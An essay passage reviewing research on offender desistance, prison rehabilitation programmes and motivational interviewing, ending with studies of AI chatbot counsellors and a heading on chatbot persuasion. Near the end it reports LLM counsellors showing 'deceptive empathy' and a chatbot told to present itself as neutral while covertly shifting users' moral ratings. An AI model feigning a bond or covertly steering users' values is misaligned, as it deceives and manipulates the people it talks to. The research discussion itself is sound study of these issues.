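The active offenders tended to follow what Maruna calls a "condemnation script", in which they were doomed to a life of crime. A 33-year-old heroin dealer said he was resigned to being an addict until he died. The groups differed most clearly when asked what their lives would be like in five or ten years. The question made almost no sense to the active offenders, and a surprising number of them named winning the lottery as a goal.

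The people going straight told a "redemption script". They said the person who committed the crimes was never the "real me". They found a use for their wasted years, such as by warning a brother's children not to copy them. Many also described going straight as rebelling against a system that wanted to keep them in crime, so a man who had always thought of himself as a rebel could still see himself that way.

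If this story is literally true, the person's deepest values never changed. One man of 30 said that he had always been "intelligent, honest, hard working" inside. Maruna and colleagues don't take the story literally. They suggest that going straight may require some "positive illusions", and that the active offenders' talk of poverty, stigma and criminal friends was often quite realistic. This complicates Christman's test of whether a person would disown a value if he knew its history, because a man may wholeheartedly approve of who he is now based on a partly invented history. It would be harsh to conclude that his honesty isn't his own, since he put the story together himself and nobody was using it to control him. It would be harder to defend a programme whose staff gave him the same flattering story while doubting that it was true.

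Fear of prison doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the active offenders wanted to stay out too. But the researchers compared people at one point in their lives, so they can't tell whether the redemption script helped people stop offending or whether people adopted it after they had stopped. The vast majority of ex-prisoners they met were somewhere between the two groups. The script may also vary between people. In *Lived desistance*, a study of women who had stopped offending, many participants had returned to an earlier identity instead of building a new one.

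### Whether values have to change first

In *Shared Beginnings, Divergent Lives* (2003), John Laub and Robert Sampson traced 500 men who had been in Massachusetts reform schools as boys. They used criminal records up to the age of 70 and interviewed 52 of the men. Marriage, a steady job or military service often marked the turning point. A wife or a foreman kept an eye on the man, work filled his day, and he saw less of his old friends. Many of the men never decided to stop offending. By the time they noticed they had stopped, they had too much to lose by going back to crime. Laub and Sampson call this "desistance by default".

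If they are right, a person can stop offending without any change in values, or their values may change later as a by-product. Martin might never touch another weapon because he has a job and a daughter to collect from school, without ever deciding whether the killings were justified. His wife and his employer would have done a lot to help him stop, though neither was trying to change his politics.

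In *Gender, Crime, and Desistance* (2002), Peggy Giordano, Stephen Cernkovich and Jennifer Rudolph followed up women and men who had been in Ohio institutions as teenagers. Having a marriage or a job did not reliably distinguish those who had stopped offending from those who had not. The researchers proposed that a person must first be open to change and then meet a "hook", such as a child, a job or a religion, that she recognises as a way out. She builds a new picture of herself around it, and eventually crime loses its appeal. On this account, values change late in the process, and the person brings about most of the change herself, using whatever hooks her circumstances offer.

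In *Desistance and the "Feared Self"* (2009), Ray Paternoster and Shawn Bushway argue that a man keeps his criminal identity as long as he thinks it benefits him. Then setbacks he had blamed on bad luck, such as a divorce and a second sentence, begin to seem connected, and he sees the person he will become if he carries on. He decides to be someone else, and only then looks for a job and new friends. *Offenders Narratives on Criminal Desistance While Serving a Prison Sentence* (2021) agrees that a clear change of identity seems decisive, and adds that merely trying to avoid prison is not enough.

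The disagreement is partly about timing, and life stories are poor evidence of timing because people remember events in the order that makes most sense to them. It may also reflect the jobs available, since Laub and Sampson's men came of age when unskilled men could find steady factory work and most of Giordano's participants did not. A man who has already begun to change is also probably more likely to find a wife or keep a job. Comparisons between volunteers and everyone else have the same problem.

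The feared self is the most tempting of these ideas for programme designers because another person can supply it, just as facilitators on the Healthy Identity Intervention already try to supply disillusionment. A counsellor can ask Martin what he is afraid of becoming and leave the answer to him, but one who keeps telling him that he will die alone in a cell, whatever the actual odds, is exploiting a fear. Martin might describe both approaches in the same way when he tells his life story ten years later.

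### What other people have to do

Fergus McNeill, a criminologist at Glasgow, argued in 2012 that psychologists had been treating one kind of rehabilitation as if it were the whole. He distinguishes four:

- Personal rehabilitation is change in the individual's motives, skills and outlook.
- Legal rehabilitation restores his standing as a citizen, for example by letting an old conviction lapse.
- Moral rehabilitation means making good the harm, and it can run both ways if the community has also wronged him.
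- Social rehabilitation is other people's willingness to accept him back.

McNeill argues that the first can fail without the others. *An exploratory study of the experiences of a small sample of men* (Wakeling and Saloo, 2018) illustrates this through interviews with six men who had taken a Sex Offender Treatment Programme in prison and later committed another sexual offence. One said that he would always be on the sex offenders' register and under suspicion, so there was "no point in trying". Another man's main supporter had died of cancer, and he had lost most of his friends because of his conviction. He told the interviewer, "I am not what I did", which is close to the redemption script. He said it in prison after reoffending, so we don't know whether he believed it earlier, but believing in a good core self clearly doesn't prove that a man has stopped offending.

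The register may still be justified as protection for the public. But if Martin reoffends after two years in which no one would employ him or rent him a room, his relapse is poor evidence that he never really changed his mind.

### Learning the right answers

In the life stories, people mostly describe directing their own change. In prison, officials judge the change and control the rewards, so we need to distinguish owned change from performed change. A change is owned if the person holds the new value as his own and would keep it if nobody with power over him were watching. It is performed if he only says and does what a changed person would.

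Crewe (2011), in *Depth, weight, tightness*, argues that English prisons now encourage prisoners to put on a performance. Staff are much less brutal than they were in the 1980s and rely more on "soft power", meaning risk assessments, privileges and reports. Crewe calls the result "tightness". A prisoner has to show that he is working on himself, and can't just obey and be left alone. A careless remark can stay in his file for years. Courses are officially voluntary, but one man said that "if you don't go on them, you don't get out". Staff told another that he had too few defects to need a course, and his parole papers then recorded that he hadn't done enough courses.

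Many prisoners told Crewe that they had to invent a version of themselves for the system. In one course, a tutor asked a man what he would do if he ran into an ex-girlfriend with her new partner. The man said he would say hello, but the tutor didn't believe him. So he said he would buy the new partner a drink and then attack him with the glass, and the tutor said he had expected that answer. Presumably this made the man look more honest on paper, but he had to claim a violent impulse he said he didn't have before he could appear to improve.

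Crewe also draws on Dany Lacombe's 2008 study of treatment for sex offenders, in which staff taught men that every part of their personality was connected to their offending. Some of the men made up life stories to satisfy the staff. Staff might see a man as "in denial" if he disputed the official account, or as trying to please if he accepted it too eagerly. In 1999, Kathryn Fox described a similar problem in a Vermont prison programme for violent men, where staff tended to treat objections to their theory as more criminal thinking. Some men really are in denial, and a tutor can't accept every excuse. But if staff treat disagreement as a symptom, they can't learn much from a man's agreement either.

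Sex offenders in England needed treatment courses to reach an open prison and eventually go free, according to the Howard League's *The end of sex offender treatment programmes* (2017). One of the six men Wakeling and Saloo interviewed said he had been "ticking boxes", though he blamed himself, not the course. Most of the others found it gruelling but useful. They said it had taught them to solve problems and to see how their behaviour affected other people, but that loneliness, unemployment and other troubles after release had made it harder to use what they learned.

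### Sincere change in borrowed words

Some prisoners are sincere, but it isn't clear that they are thinking for themselves. *Power, shame and social relations in prisons* (Ievins, 2020) reports on 102 interviews in England and 30 in Norway, part of a project on how prisons treat men convicted of sex offences. When asked how he had changed, one man in England talked at length about his "schemas", a psychologist's term for habits of thought. Another always wore a wristband that read "Managing my risk". Ievins thinks these men meant what they said, and that the prison's way of talking had become part of how they saw themselves. Kelman would probably ask whether they had connected this language to anything else they valued.

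More often, the men in England pretended to accept what staff wanted or rejected it. Lesley, who at 19 had sex with a 14-year-old, kept calling it a relationship, and staff told him at length that it was grooming. "I couldn't be honest," he said, because staff would have told him he was wrong. Staff had good reason to challenge him, since a 14-year-old cannot consent. But learning to say "grooming" would not show whether he understood what he had done to her. Staff might have found out more by letting him keep saying "relationship" and asking what it had been like for the girl.

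In *The Stains of Imprisonment* (2023), Ievins argues that the English prison she studied marked men as permanently shameful and so discouraged them from thinking seriously about the harm they had done. Norwegian prisons make fewer specific demands about how men should show they have changed. At best this gives them room to work on themselves, but leaving people alone with their values also has drawbacks. Many of the Norwegian prisoners complained that they couldn't get treatment and that their sentences felt empty.

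### The Healthy Sex Programme

*Participant views of the Healthy Sex Programme* (Blagden, Vinter and colleagues, 2026), which the Ministry of Justice commissioned, provides the most detailed recent evidence that people can value this kind of work. The programme is for prisoners in England and Wales whose sexual interests, such as an attraction to children, are linked to their offending. Each participant spends 12 to 30 hours alone with a therapist, and together they choose from more than 40 optional exercises. The researchers interviewed 34 people in five prisons who had finished the programme.

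Almost all participants praised their therapists, and many contrasted the sessions with group courses that had taken everyone through the same manual. One said it was probably the first time he had been fully open with anyone. A gay man said the programme had helped him separate being gay from being attracted to boys, two things he had always confused. Another had been convinced that he was "doomed" and beyond help, much like the active offenders in Liverpool, and left with some hope. The tailoring had limits. One participant asked to work on what he saw as an addiction to pornography, which he thought had led to his offence, but staff told him there wasn't time.

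Few of those interviewed expected their attraction to disappear. They wanted to manage it, usually because they did not want to create another victim. In Frankfurt's terms, they resemble an addict who wants to be free of his craving, because they identify with their rejection of the desire rather than with the desire itself. A few carried smelling salts to interrupt fantasies. Smelling ammonia doesn't give anyone a reason to change, but these men understood its purpose and used it to serve a value they already held.

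Privacy from other prisoners didn't remove the fear of officials. One man understated how often he masturbated because he thought the parole board might hear of it. Someone reading his answers would have thought his urges were under control. Blagden and colleagues also noticed that many participants had trouble giving examples of how they managed sexual thoughts. They suspect that an hour was too short to build trust, and point out that people at parole hearings have to make the same disclosures with just as little time to build it.

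The programme also teaches terms such as "Old Me", "New Me" and "Compassionate Me", and many participants used them. Eighteen of the 34 had already been through the older Sex Offender Treatment Programme, so they had years of practice in talking like this. Learned terms can still help people, and an example of someone using one is more informative than a fluent definition. One man with a long history of self-harm said that three weeks earlier, when he was feeling very low, he had used his "compassionate side" to pull himself out of it.

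The sample probably over-represents people who were satisfied with the programme. Staff in the prisons' psychology and programme departments passed on the invitations, and the researchers interviewed only people who had finished, although 91 of the 96 people who started in 2023/24 did so. The interviewees were all in prison, where there are no children to meet and little chance of a relationship, so they had little opportunity to test what they had learned. One described himself as having "all the gear and no idea". The interviews can't show whether the programme prevents crime, and an earlier follow-up of 112 participants found that they reoffended at about the rate their risk scores predicted.

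### How far to trust a life story

Most of these studies ask people to look back, and a person who has changed has reason to remember his past as leading up to the change. The samples are also small and partly self-selected. Wakeling and Saloo identified 19 suitable men and interviewed six. One way to rely less on memory is to collect accounts during treatment. *How is a sex offender treatment programme experienced?* (Mugford, Satchell and colleagues, 2025) used reflective diaries kept by men in treatment. A diary records doubts that a man later forgets, but if staff can read it, he will write with them in mind.

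A newer difficulty is that the redemption script has become well known. Maruna and colleagues suggested in 2004 that probation officers might draw on its language, which was reasonable advice if the story helps people stop. But when officers teach the script, researchers can no longer learn much from hearing clients tell it. Screeche-Powell (2026), in *Making Good To Making Space*, argues that redemption has become the dominant form in which people with convictions can speak about their experience and be taken seriously, and asks what it leaves out. A man who is still angry about his sentence, or who stopped offending because he got tired, may learn not to mention it. Interviewers now have to ask where people learned to tell their story this way, whereas in 1996 they could be fairly sure that nobody had coached them.

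### Signs that a change is the person's own

Watson and Kenyon, psychologists in the prison service's counter-terrorism centre, have to judge in practice whether an offender's change is sincere. In *Measuring change in terrorism offenders* (2025), they say current evidence suggests that deliberate deception is uncommon, and they advise assessors to look for behaviour that stays consistent across settings and over time. But people convicted of terrorism live under such tight restrictions that they have few chances to show such consistency. They also warn against treating a lapse as proof that the change was false, since stigma and pressure after release can overwhelm a sincere person.

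The interviews suggest some more specific signs that Martin's rejection of violence is his own:

- He says much the same thing to people who can't reward him for it, such as an old friend or a researcher with no say over his release.
- He acts on it when it costs him something, and still does so after supervision ends.
- He can explain it in his own words, connect it to things he cared about before, and name something that he thinks the programme got wrong.
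- He can describe what staff did to bring the change about, including what he disliked, and he still approves of the result.

None of these is conclusive. A shy man, or one with a learning disability, may have changed completely but explain it badly. Telling an old comrade that the killings were wrong could put Martin in danger, so his silence proves little. An independent interviewer could make better use of the list than a parole board, because prisoners would prepare a disagreement with the programme once they heard that the board liked to see one.

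## Motivational interviewing: trials and session recordings

The people in those life stories mostly found their own reasons to stop offending. Motivational interviewing is meant to help a person find such reasons and say them aloud. The American psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, for people who drank too much, and then developed it with Stephen Rollnick of Cardiff University. More than 30 countries now use it in their courts, prisons or probation services, according to *Motivational Interviewing with Offenders* (Stinson and Clark, 2017).

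Motivational interviewing is probably the best candidate for a technique that changes people's values without imposing someone else's, because clients supply the arguments themselves. But the counsellor usually hopes the client will reach a particular conclusion, and has a lot of influence over which of the client's arguments they discuss.

### How a session works

Miller and Rollnick insist that the techniques are not enough without an attitude they call the "spirit" of the method. *Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rollnick, 2023) describes it as partnership, acceptance, compassion and empowerment. In practice, the counsellor treats the client as the expert on his own life and accepts that the decision is his.

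The counsellor has four tasks over a course of sessions: building trust (engaging), agreeing with the client what to work on (focusing), drawing out his reasons for change (evoking), and helping him decide what to do (planning). The University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024), a guide for practitioners, tells counsellors to resist explaining why the client should change, and to start planning only when he shows signs of readiness.

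While evoking, the counsellor listens for change talk, meaning anything the client says in favour of change. It may express a desire, ability, reason or need to change, and later a commitment or a first step. Sustain talk is anything the client says in favour of staying the same. Ambivalent clients produce both, often in one sentence.

Suppose Martin is on licence for storing weapons, and an old comrade has got back in touch with him. His probation officer, Ruth, begins with an open question, which he can't answer with a yes or no: "How has it been, hearing from him again?" Martin says, "Good, mostly. He's the only one who visited me inside. But he wants me to keep a box for him, and I haven't said yes."

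"You haven't said yes," says Ruth. This is a simple reflection, which repeats part of what Martin said and invites him to go on. He tells her that last time he never asked what was in the boxes, and then he saw the dead driver's wife in court. Ruth replies, "You don't want to be the man who doesn't ask." This is a complex reflection, which adds a meaning he hadn't put into words. He can correct it if she has guessed wrong.

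"No," says Martin. "And I have my daughter at weekends now. But I'm not a traitor. Their side did far worse to us." He has moved from change talk to sustain talk. Ruth affirms him, "It took some nerve not to say yes on the spot," then asks for more change talk: "What would turning him down mean for you and your daughter?" Martin says he would be there when she starts school.

Ruth finishes with a summary: "He stood by you when nobody else did. You also keep thinking about the driver's wife, you don't want to take things in without asking, and you want to be around when your daughter starts school. Where does that leave you?"

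### How the counsellor steers

Ruth said nothing false, and nearly everything in her summary came from Martin, but the summary contained one reason to help his friend and three reasons not to. She repeated only one half of his first answer, the part about the box. If she had said "He stuck by you" instead, they would probably have spent the next five minutes on loyalty. She also never took up his claim that the other side did worse.

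Miller and Rollnick (2009) say openly in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* that the counsellor deliberately listens for change talk, elicits it, responds selectively to it, and tries to weaken the client's defence of the status quo. They borrowed much of their method from Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred counselling, who would have strongly disliked this part of it.

Critics can reasonably call this covert reinforcement. The counsellor rewards some remarks with her interest, so the client makes more like them and gradually persuades himself. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Miller (2012) describes the mechanism in much the same way. He says that people who argue for a position on something that matters to them tend to move towards it, as long as they don't feel coerced, and he cites Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance and Daryl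 Bem's theory that people learn what they think partly by hearing what they say.

One defence of selective reflection is that every listener selects. Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's sessions and found that Rogers responded differently to different kinds of remark. Miller notes that Rogers was unaware of this and denied it. A counsellor may therefore steer a client without meaning to. This is a good reason for counsellors to pay attention to what they reflect, but it doesn't show that their choices should all favour one side.

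Miller and Rollnick also say that the method can't create motivation in someone who has none. That seems too confident given the research Miller relies on. In Festinger's best-known experiment, students who accepted a dollar to tell someone that a dull task was fun later rated the task as more enjoyable than other students did. They hadn't already held that view, so talking can apparently create an attitude as well as uncover one.

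A better defence, in line with Strudler's account of manipulation, is that the method probably doesn't depend on secrecy. Ruth could tell Martin at the start, "I'm going to ask mostly about your reasons for turning him down, because people who say such reasons aloud tend to act on them." He might roll his eyes, but he would still want to see his daughter start school. Researchers could test this by giving the explanation to half the clients in a trial. The critics would be right if the method stopped working for those clients.

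### When the method should not be used

Miller and Rollnick allow counsellors to use motivational interviewing with people whom a court has ordered into treatment, provided the change is in the client's own interest and not that of another person, a service or an organisation. They think it would be unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or get someone to consent to research.

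The 2013 edition of their textbook advises a counsellor who disagrees with her client about what is good for him to tell him so and renegotiate what they are working on. The more personally invested she is in a particular outcome, the less appropriate it is for her to steer him. If she has both such an investment and coercive power over him, she should not steer him at all.

Miller discusses when a counsellor should stay neutral, a stance he calls equipoise. If a client is deciding whether to have children, the choice is none of the counsellor's business. Miller would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, and he leans towards steering a drunk driver, who endangers other people too. For cases in between, he likes a test from his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet, and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary,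 and considers whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion.

To stay neutral, the counsellor uses a decisional balance. She asks about the advantages and drawbacks of both choices, and gives them equal attention when she reflects, affirms and summarises. Ruth would have responded to both "he's the only one who visited me" and "I haven't said yes." Miller and Rollnick recommend this only when the counsellor doesn't want to influence the choice. When a client is stuck between two options, they think that drawing out sustain talk can work against change.

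In 2009 the justification for steering was the client's own interest, but in the drunk driver's case it is partly the safety of strangers. Both are reasons to steer Martin away from taking the box, since taking it could send him back to prison and get someone killed. The two reasons don't coincide when the topic is his politics. The waitress would surely want Ruth to steer him away from weapons, but if his cause is unpopular, she might be just as pleased if Ruth steered him away from that too. A counsellor who uses Moyers's test learns what the public would like, which is a poor guide to handling beliefs that the law protects from the public.

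### Probation officers and counter-extremism agencies

Ruth can start the process that sends Martin back to prison, and if he reoffends, her managers will ask what she missed. On a strict reading of the 2013 guidance, she shouldn't steer him. But Stinson and Clark wrote their book for people in her job, and they teach officers to steer conversations towards change talk and commitment.

They would probably reply that Ruth will influence Martin whatever she does, and that the usual alternatives are worse. Stinson and Clark describe a set of recorded probation appointments in which an officer talked more than 70% of the time. They also cite an early study of problem drinkers in which a confrontational style produced twice as much resistance as a supportive one, and the more the counsellor confronted clients, the more they were drinking a year later. This is a strong case for listening instead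 of lecturing, but a weaker one for steering, because Ruth could listen just as carefully and stay neutral.

The officer's own stake in the outcome also matters. Every decent officer hopes that her clients will do well, but her stake becomes a problem when it can diverge from the client's interests. That can hardly happen with the box, but it easily can with whether Martin renounces his cause, since a recantation would look good in her report and he might lose every friend he has.

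Agencies that run counter-extremism programmes are in a more difficult position because they have to show results to ministers, who may want militants to recant regardless of how dangerous they are. An agency could come closer to meeting Miller and Rollnick's conditions if it hired counsellors who have no say over release and report only threats of serious harm. It could also limit the agreed goal to avoiding violence. With these changes it would lose much of the information it now gets from sessions, and many agencies would presumably refuse.

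### Trials of the method

In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller (2023) counts hundreds of controlled trials. Reviewers usually combine such trials by expressing each result in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The two best-known meta-analyses give a fairly consistent picture:

- Lundahl and colleagues (2010) combined 119 studies of drinking, drug use, smoking and other behaviour. The effect was 0.28 compared with weak alternatives such as a waiting list or a leaflet. Compared with other specific treatments it was 0.09, which was not statistically significant.
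- Smedslund and colleagues (2011) reviewed 59 studies of alcohol and drug use for the Campbell Collaboration. Compared with no treatment, the effect was 0.79 immediately afterwards, 0.17 at short follow-up and 0.15 at medium follow-up. At long follow-up it was 0.06, also not significant.

An effect of 0.28 means that about 61% of the people who received the counselling did better than the average person who didn't. This is a worthwhile benefit from one or two sessions, which is often all the counselling takes, but it changes people only modestly, and much of the effect fades.

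Results also vary widely. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use*, a 2025 review of interventions for homeless people, found that motivational interviewing reduced substance use by 0.27 standard deviations across three studies. The confidence interval just included zero, and the reviewers had low confidence in two of the three studies. When Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018) set out to review the existing reviews in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, they wrote that it was still unclear whom the method helps most.

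There is less evidence for people who have offended. Mary McMurran's 2009 systematic review found 13 published studies and six dissertations, most of them about people who misused drugs or alcohol. Some reported that clients stayed in treatment longer, were more motivated or offended less, but the results were inconsistent. McMurran asked researchers to check whether staff were really delivering motivational interviewing.

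Three later randomised trials are mostly discouraging about behaviour:

- In Sweden, Forsberg and colleagues (2011) assigned 296 drug-using prisoners to five sessions of motivational interviewing with prison staff or to an ordinary planning interview. After release, all the groups were using less, with no significant difference between them. Many participants were lost to follow-up.
- Walters and colleagues (2010) trained a randomly chosen group of American probation officers in the method. The officers became better at it, but the people they supervised did no better.
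- Lerch and colleagues (2017) assigned 360 American probationers with drug problems to an in-person session, a computer program based on similar ideas, or ordinary supervision. After two months, people who had used the program were more likely than those under ordinary supervision to have started treatment. Neither intervention reduced drug use.

Stinson and Clark write that motivational interviewing "works" with offenders. That may be fair for getting people into treatment and keeping them there, but the evidence that it reduces crime is weak. None of these three trials tried to change a moral or political belief.

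### What coders listen for

Researchers who study motivational interviewing record sessions and give the transcripts to trained coders, so they can examine what happened in them. Evaluators of deradicalization courses can seldom do this.

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) explains the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, a common system for coding sessions. Coders split the transcript into utterances, each expressing a single thought. They label the counsellor's utterances as reflections, questions, other moves that fit the method, or moves that conflict with it, such as confronting the client. They label the client's utterances as change talk, sustain talk or neutral. They then calculate the percentage of the counsellor's utterances that fit the method, the number of reflections per question, and change talk as a share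 of all change and sustain talk.

A second system, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, covers only the counsellor. Coders give overall marks out of five for her technique and relationship with the client, and count particular behaviours. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, list the thresholds for good practice as four out of five on both marks, at least two reflections per question, and at least half of all reflections being complex.

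Coding a session takes skill and many hours, so most trials skip it. Jha and colleagues point out that, as a result, we often don't know what the counsellors in a trial actually did.

### Change talk as a mechanism

Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, proposed that the method has a relational ingredient, the counsellor's empathy and spirit, and a technical one, the counsellor's skill in evoking change talk. If the technical ingredient produces the change, skilful counsellors should evoke more change talk, and clients who produce more of it should change more.

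Molly Magill and colleagues tested both steps in *A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* (2018), which covered 36 studies and about 3,000 people. They report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Counsellors who used more of the method's skills heard more change talk (0.55), but they also heard more sustain talk (0.40), perhaps because people talk more to a good listener. Change talk as a share of what the client said rose only slightly with the counsellor's adherence to the method (0.11).

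The link to later behaviour was also weak. Clients with a higher share of change talk reduced their risky behaviour more, but the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences in outcome between people. The amount of change talk alone did not predict the outcome, but people who argued more for their habit (sustain talk) did worse, with a correlation of 0.19. Magill and colleagues found no support for the relational ingredient as a direct cause.

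So change talk is a much poorer sign of change than the training books suggest. It also may not cause change, since a smoker who is close to quitting will talk more about quitting whatever the counsellor does. There is better evidence that counsellors can influence what clients say. Glynn and Moyers (2010) had counsellors switch back and forth within one session between evoking change talk and neutrally analysing the person's drinking, and heavy-drinking students produced more change talk when counsellors were evoking it. The study does not show that this affected how much the students drank.

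The timing of planning matters too. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial in which the manual required every client to make a plan for change by the end of a single session. This went well for about two-thirds of them, who as a group stayed almost completely off drugs for a year. The other third kept using, though less often than before. The linguist Paul Amrhein analysed the recordings and found that these clients' commitment had been growing until the planning began, then dropped back to zero. A skilled counsellor would have noticed and stopped, but the counsellors in the trial were following the manual.

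Coders can't tell from a recording whether a client is sincere, which is a bigger problem in probation than in a smoking clinic. "I need to stay away from him" counts as change talk whether or not Martin means it. The coding categories also don't separate a change of values from a change of plan. "I'd lose my weekends with my daughter" and "That driver had done nothing to deserve it" are both coded as reasons for change, but only the second bears on whether the killing was wrong.

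### AI systems that deliver it

Motivational interviewing is hard to learn and counsellors need continuing supervision, so developers have a reason to automate it. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve et al., 2025), a review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, covers 15 studies from 2018 to early 2025. Nine of the systems followed written rules and only four used large language models. Six studies were about smoking. People generally liked the systems and often called them nonjudgmental, but only six studies checked whether the system followed the method faithfully. Three studies were randomised trials, all with smokers, and none of the 15 measured behaviour over the long term.

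Later studies of language models either compare a model's replies with a human's or, in a few cases, let real people talk to the model.

Jha and colleagues used the integrity code to compare ten language models with an addiction psychiatrist. They also tested the three best models on 34 transcripts of her real sessions in Bengaluru. Each model wrote its own reply to every patient line, and coders scored the results without knowing who had written them. Up to 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. The best model ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts. In a separate test on written practice sessions, two other psychiatrists tried to tell the models from the human and were right 56% of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the sessions came from a model, so answering "model" every time would have been right about 67% of the time.

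These were 2025 models, and newer ones are presumably better at this. But the patients' lines were fixed in advance, so no model had to deal with the effect of its own words. The models also wrote 27 to 46 words at a time, while the psychiatrist typically used seven. Patients who get such long replies after every remark may soon spend more time reading than talking.

*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison over 3,706 therapist turns, many from demonstration videos. A small OpenAI model's replies seldom resembled the therapist's in wording or content (0.29 on a scale where 1 means identical), but an automated judge rated them fairly appropriate (0.72 out of 1). Where the two differed most, the therapist was often clarifying something or ending the session, while the model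 kept expressing empathy.

Ali and colleagues tested their chatbot, MIBot, on 106 smokers. A week after one conversation of about 20 minutes, the smokers' average confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. The importance they placed on quitting rose by 0.5, and their readiness to quit did not change significantly. Automated coding classed 98% of the chatbot's utterances as consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% for a set of good human sessions. Participants rated the chatbot's empathy at 42 out of 50, a little below the 46 that nurses typically get.

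The lack of a control group matters more than usual in this study because the researchers selected people mainly for low confidence, and people selected for a low score tend to score higher next time whatever happens in between. The researchers also paid the participants, who may have wanted to be helpful. A randomised trial with 440 smokers over six months, listed in Veeva's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, is designed to provide better evidence.

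Even a real rise in motivation may not lead to action. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports on 1,297 parents, some of whom talked to a chatbot about HPV vaccination for their children, though the chatbot may not have used motivational interviewing. Immediately afterwards and 15 days later, these parents were more willing to vaccinate than parents who got no message. They were not more willing at 45 days, and they were no more likely to have their children vaccinated.

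In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) tested their chatbot, CounselLLM, with people who were ambivalent about eating better. Afterwards, participants were more likely to intend to change their diet immediately, but their knowledge and perceptions of healthy eating had not changed. Perhaps they already knew what they needed to know and the conversation motivated them. That is harmless enough when the subject is diet, but if Martin came to reject violence with no change in how he understood it, we would want to know what had caused the change.

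Tests with simulated clients avoid the cost and risk of recruiting people, but they assume in advance what the client should decide. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, created 83 artificial smokers from real conversations. At first, each client gives only reasons for and against quitting. It may discuss next steps once change talk clearly exceeds sustain talk, but it ends the session if the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment before then. This tests the counsellor's timing, which session totals don't measure. However, the counsellor succeeds fully only when the client commits to change. Any counsellor, including one trained to do well on such scores, would fail if they helped a client think carefully and decide to keep smoking.

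### Ethical objections to automated counsellors

Much of the ethical criticism of AI counsellors is about safety and honesty. Karve and colleagues found that 13 of their 15 studies described no specific protection against false or inappropriate output. Ali and colleagues did add a second model to check each reply for harmful content before the smoker saw it, and they urge companies to test the long-term effects of such products before releasing them. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 ways in which models prompted to act as therapists fell short of professional standards. One is "deceptive empathy", where a model writes "I understand" and suggests a bond that isn't there. This is a particular concern for motivational interviewing because its founders consider the techniques hollow without compassion.

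Miller and Rollnick's guidance also warns about counsellors who have a personal investment in the outcome. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can have a very large investment, even though the chatbot has no career to protect, and the client never meets that person. Bak and colleagues instructed CounselLLM to get people to reflect on the harm that unhealthy habits can do, which is ordinary for a diet counsellor and easy to disclose.

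An instruction can also describe steering as neutral. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the researchers told a chatbot that it was an ethics coach "with neutral position", but also told it to push each person's rating of an immoral act up or down, depending on their initial rating, without stating the direction. Miller asks the counsellor to decide consciously whether to steer, whereas here the researchers made that decision.

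### From smoking to politics

More than half of smokers have mixed feelings about smoking, according to Ali and colleagues. Most of them would be grateful to a counsellor who helped them quit, and hardly anyone thinks smoking is a duty. Some research findings about these smokers should apply to Martin. He will probably talk more freely to a counsellor who listens, defend his views harder if she lectures him, and withdraw if she demands a commitment too early.

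The method depends on a gap between what a person values and what he does. Stinson and Clark say that without such a gap there is no motivation. A smoker who wants to see his grandchildren grow up has one. A convinced militant may not, because he believes he is living up to his values and sacrificing a great deal to do so. If Ruth looks for a gap anyway, the easiest to find is between his militancy and his family life. Exploring that gap may well persuade him to refuse the box without changing his view of the killings, which would be disengagement without deradicalization.

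The technique would also work for extremist recruiters. A recruiter could ask a lonely 19-year-old what his people's dignity means to him, reflect back every remark about humiliation, and ask what he would need to do to live up to it. The young man would hear only his own reasons. We therefore learn very little about whether a conversation is leading somewhere good by checking that it follows the method, and a developer can't defend a chatbot simply by pointing to its coding scores.

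The biggest change is that sustain talk can be an argument and not only an obstacle. When a smoker says that cigarettes calm him down, he is describing an obstacle, and little is lost if the counsellor lets it pass. When Martin says that the other side did far worse, his claim may be true, and it bears on the question he is supposed to be thinking about. The mentor who argues with him every week at least answers that claim, whereas a counsellor who always returns to Martin's daughter leaves his strongest reason for violence unexamined, so it will still be there when his comrade next calls.

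Ruth could treat the box and the war differently. Because lives depend on Martin refusing the box, she can tell him that she wants him to refuse it and steer him openly towards that. When he talks about the rights and wrongs of the war, she can give his arguments as much attention as his doubts. If he says again that their side did far worse, she might ask what it would take for that to justify killing the driver, and then reflect his answer back to him.

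## Experiments in which AI chatbots change beliefs

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell a chatbot to change a person's mind on a particular point, so it argues from the start, whereas a counsellor who uses motivational interviewing tries not to argue. The researchers measure the person's belief before and after the conversation, and compare the results with those of people who had a different conversation.

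### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

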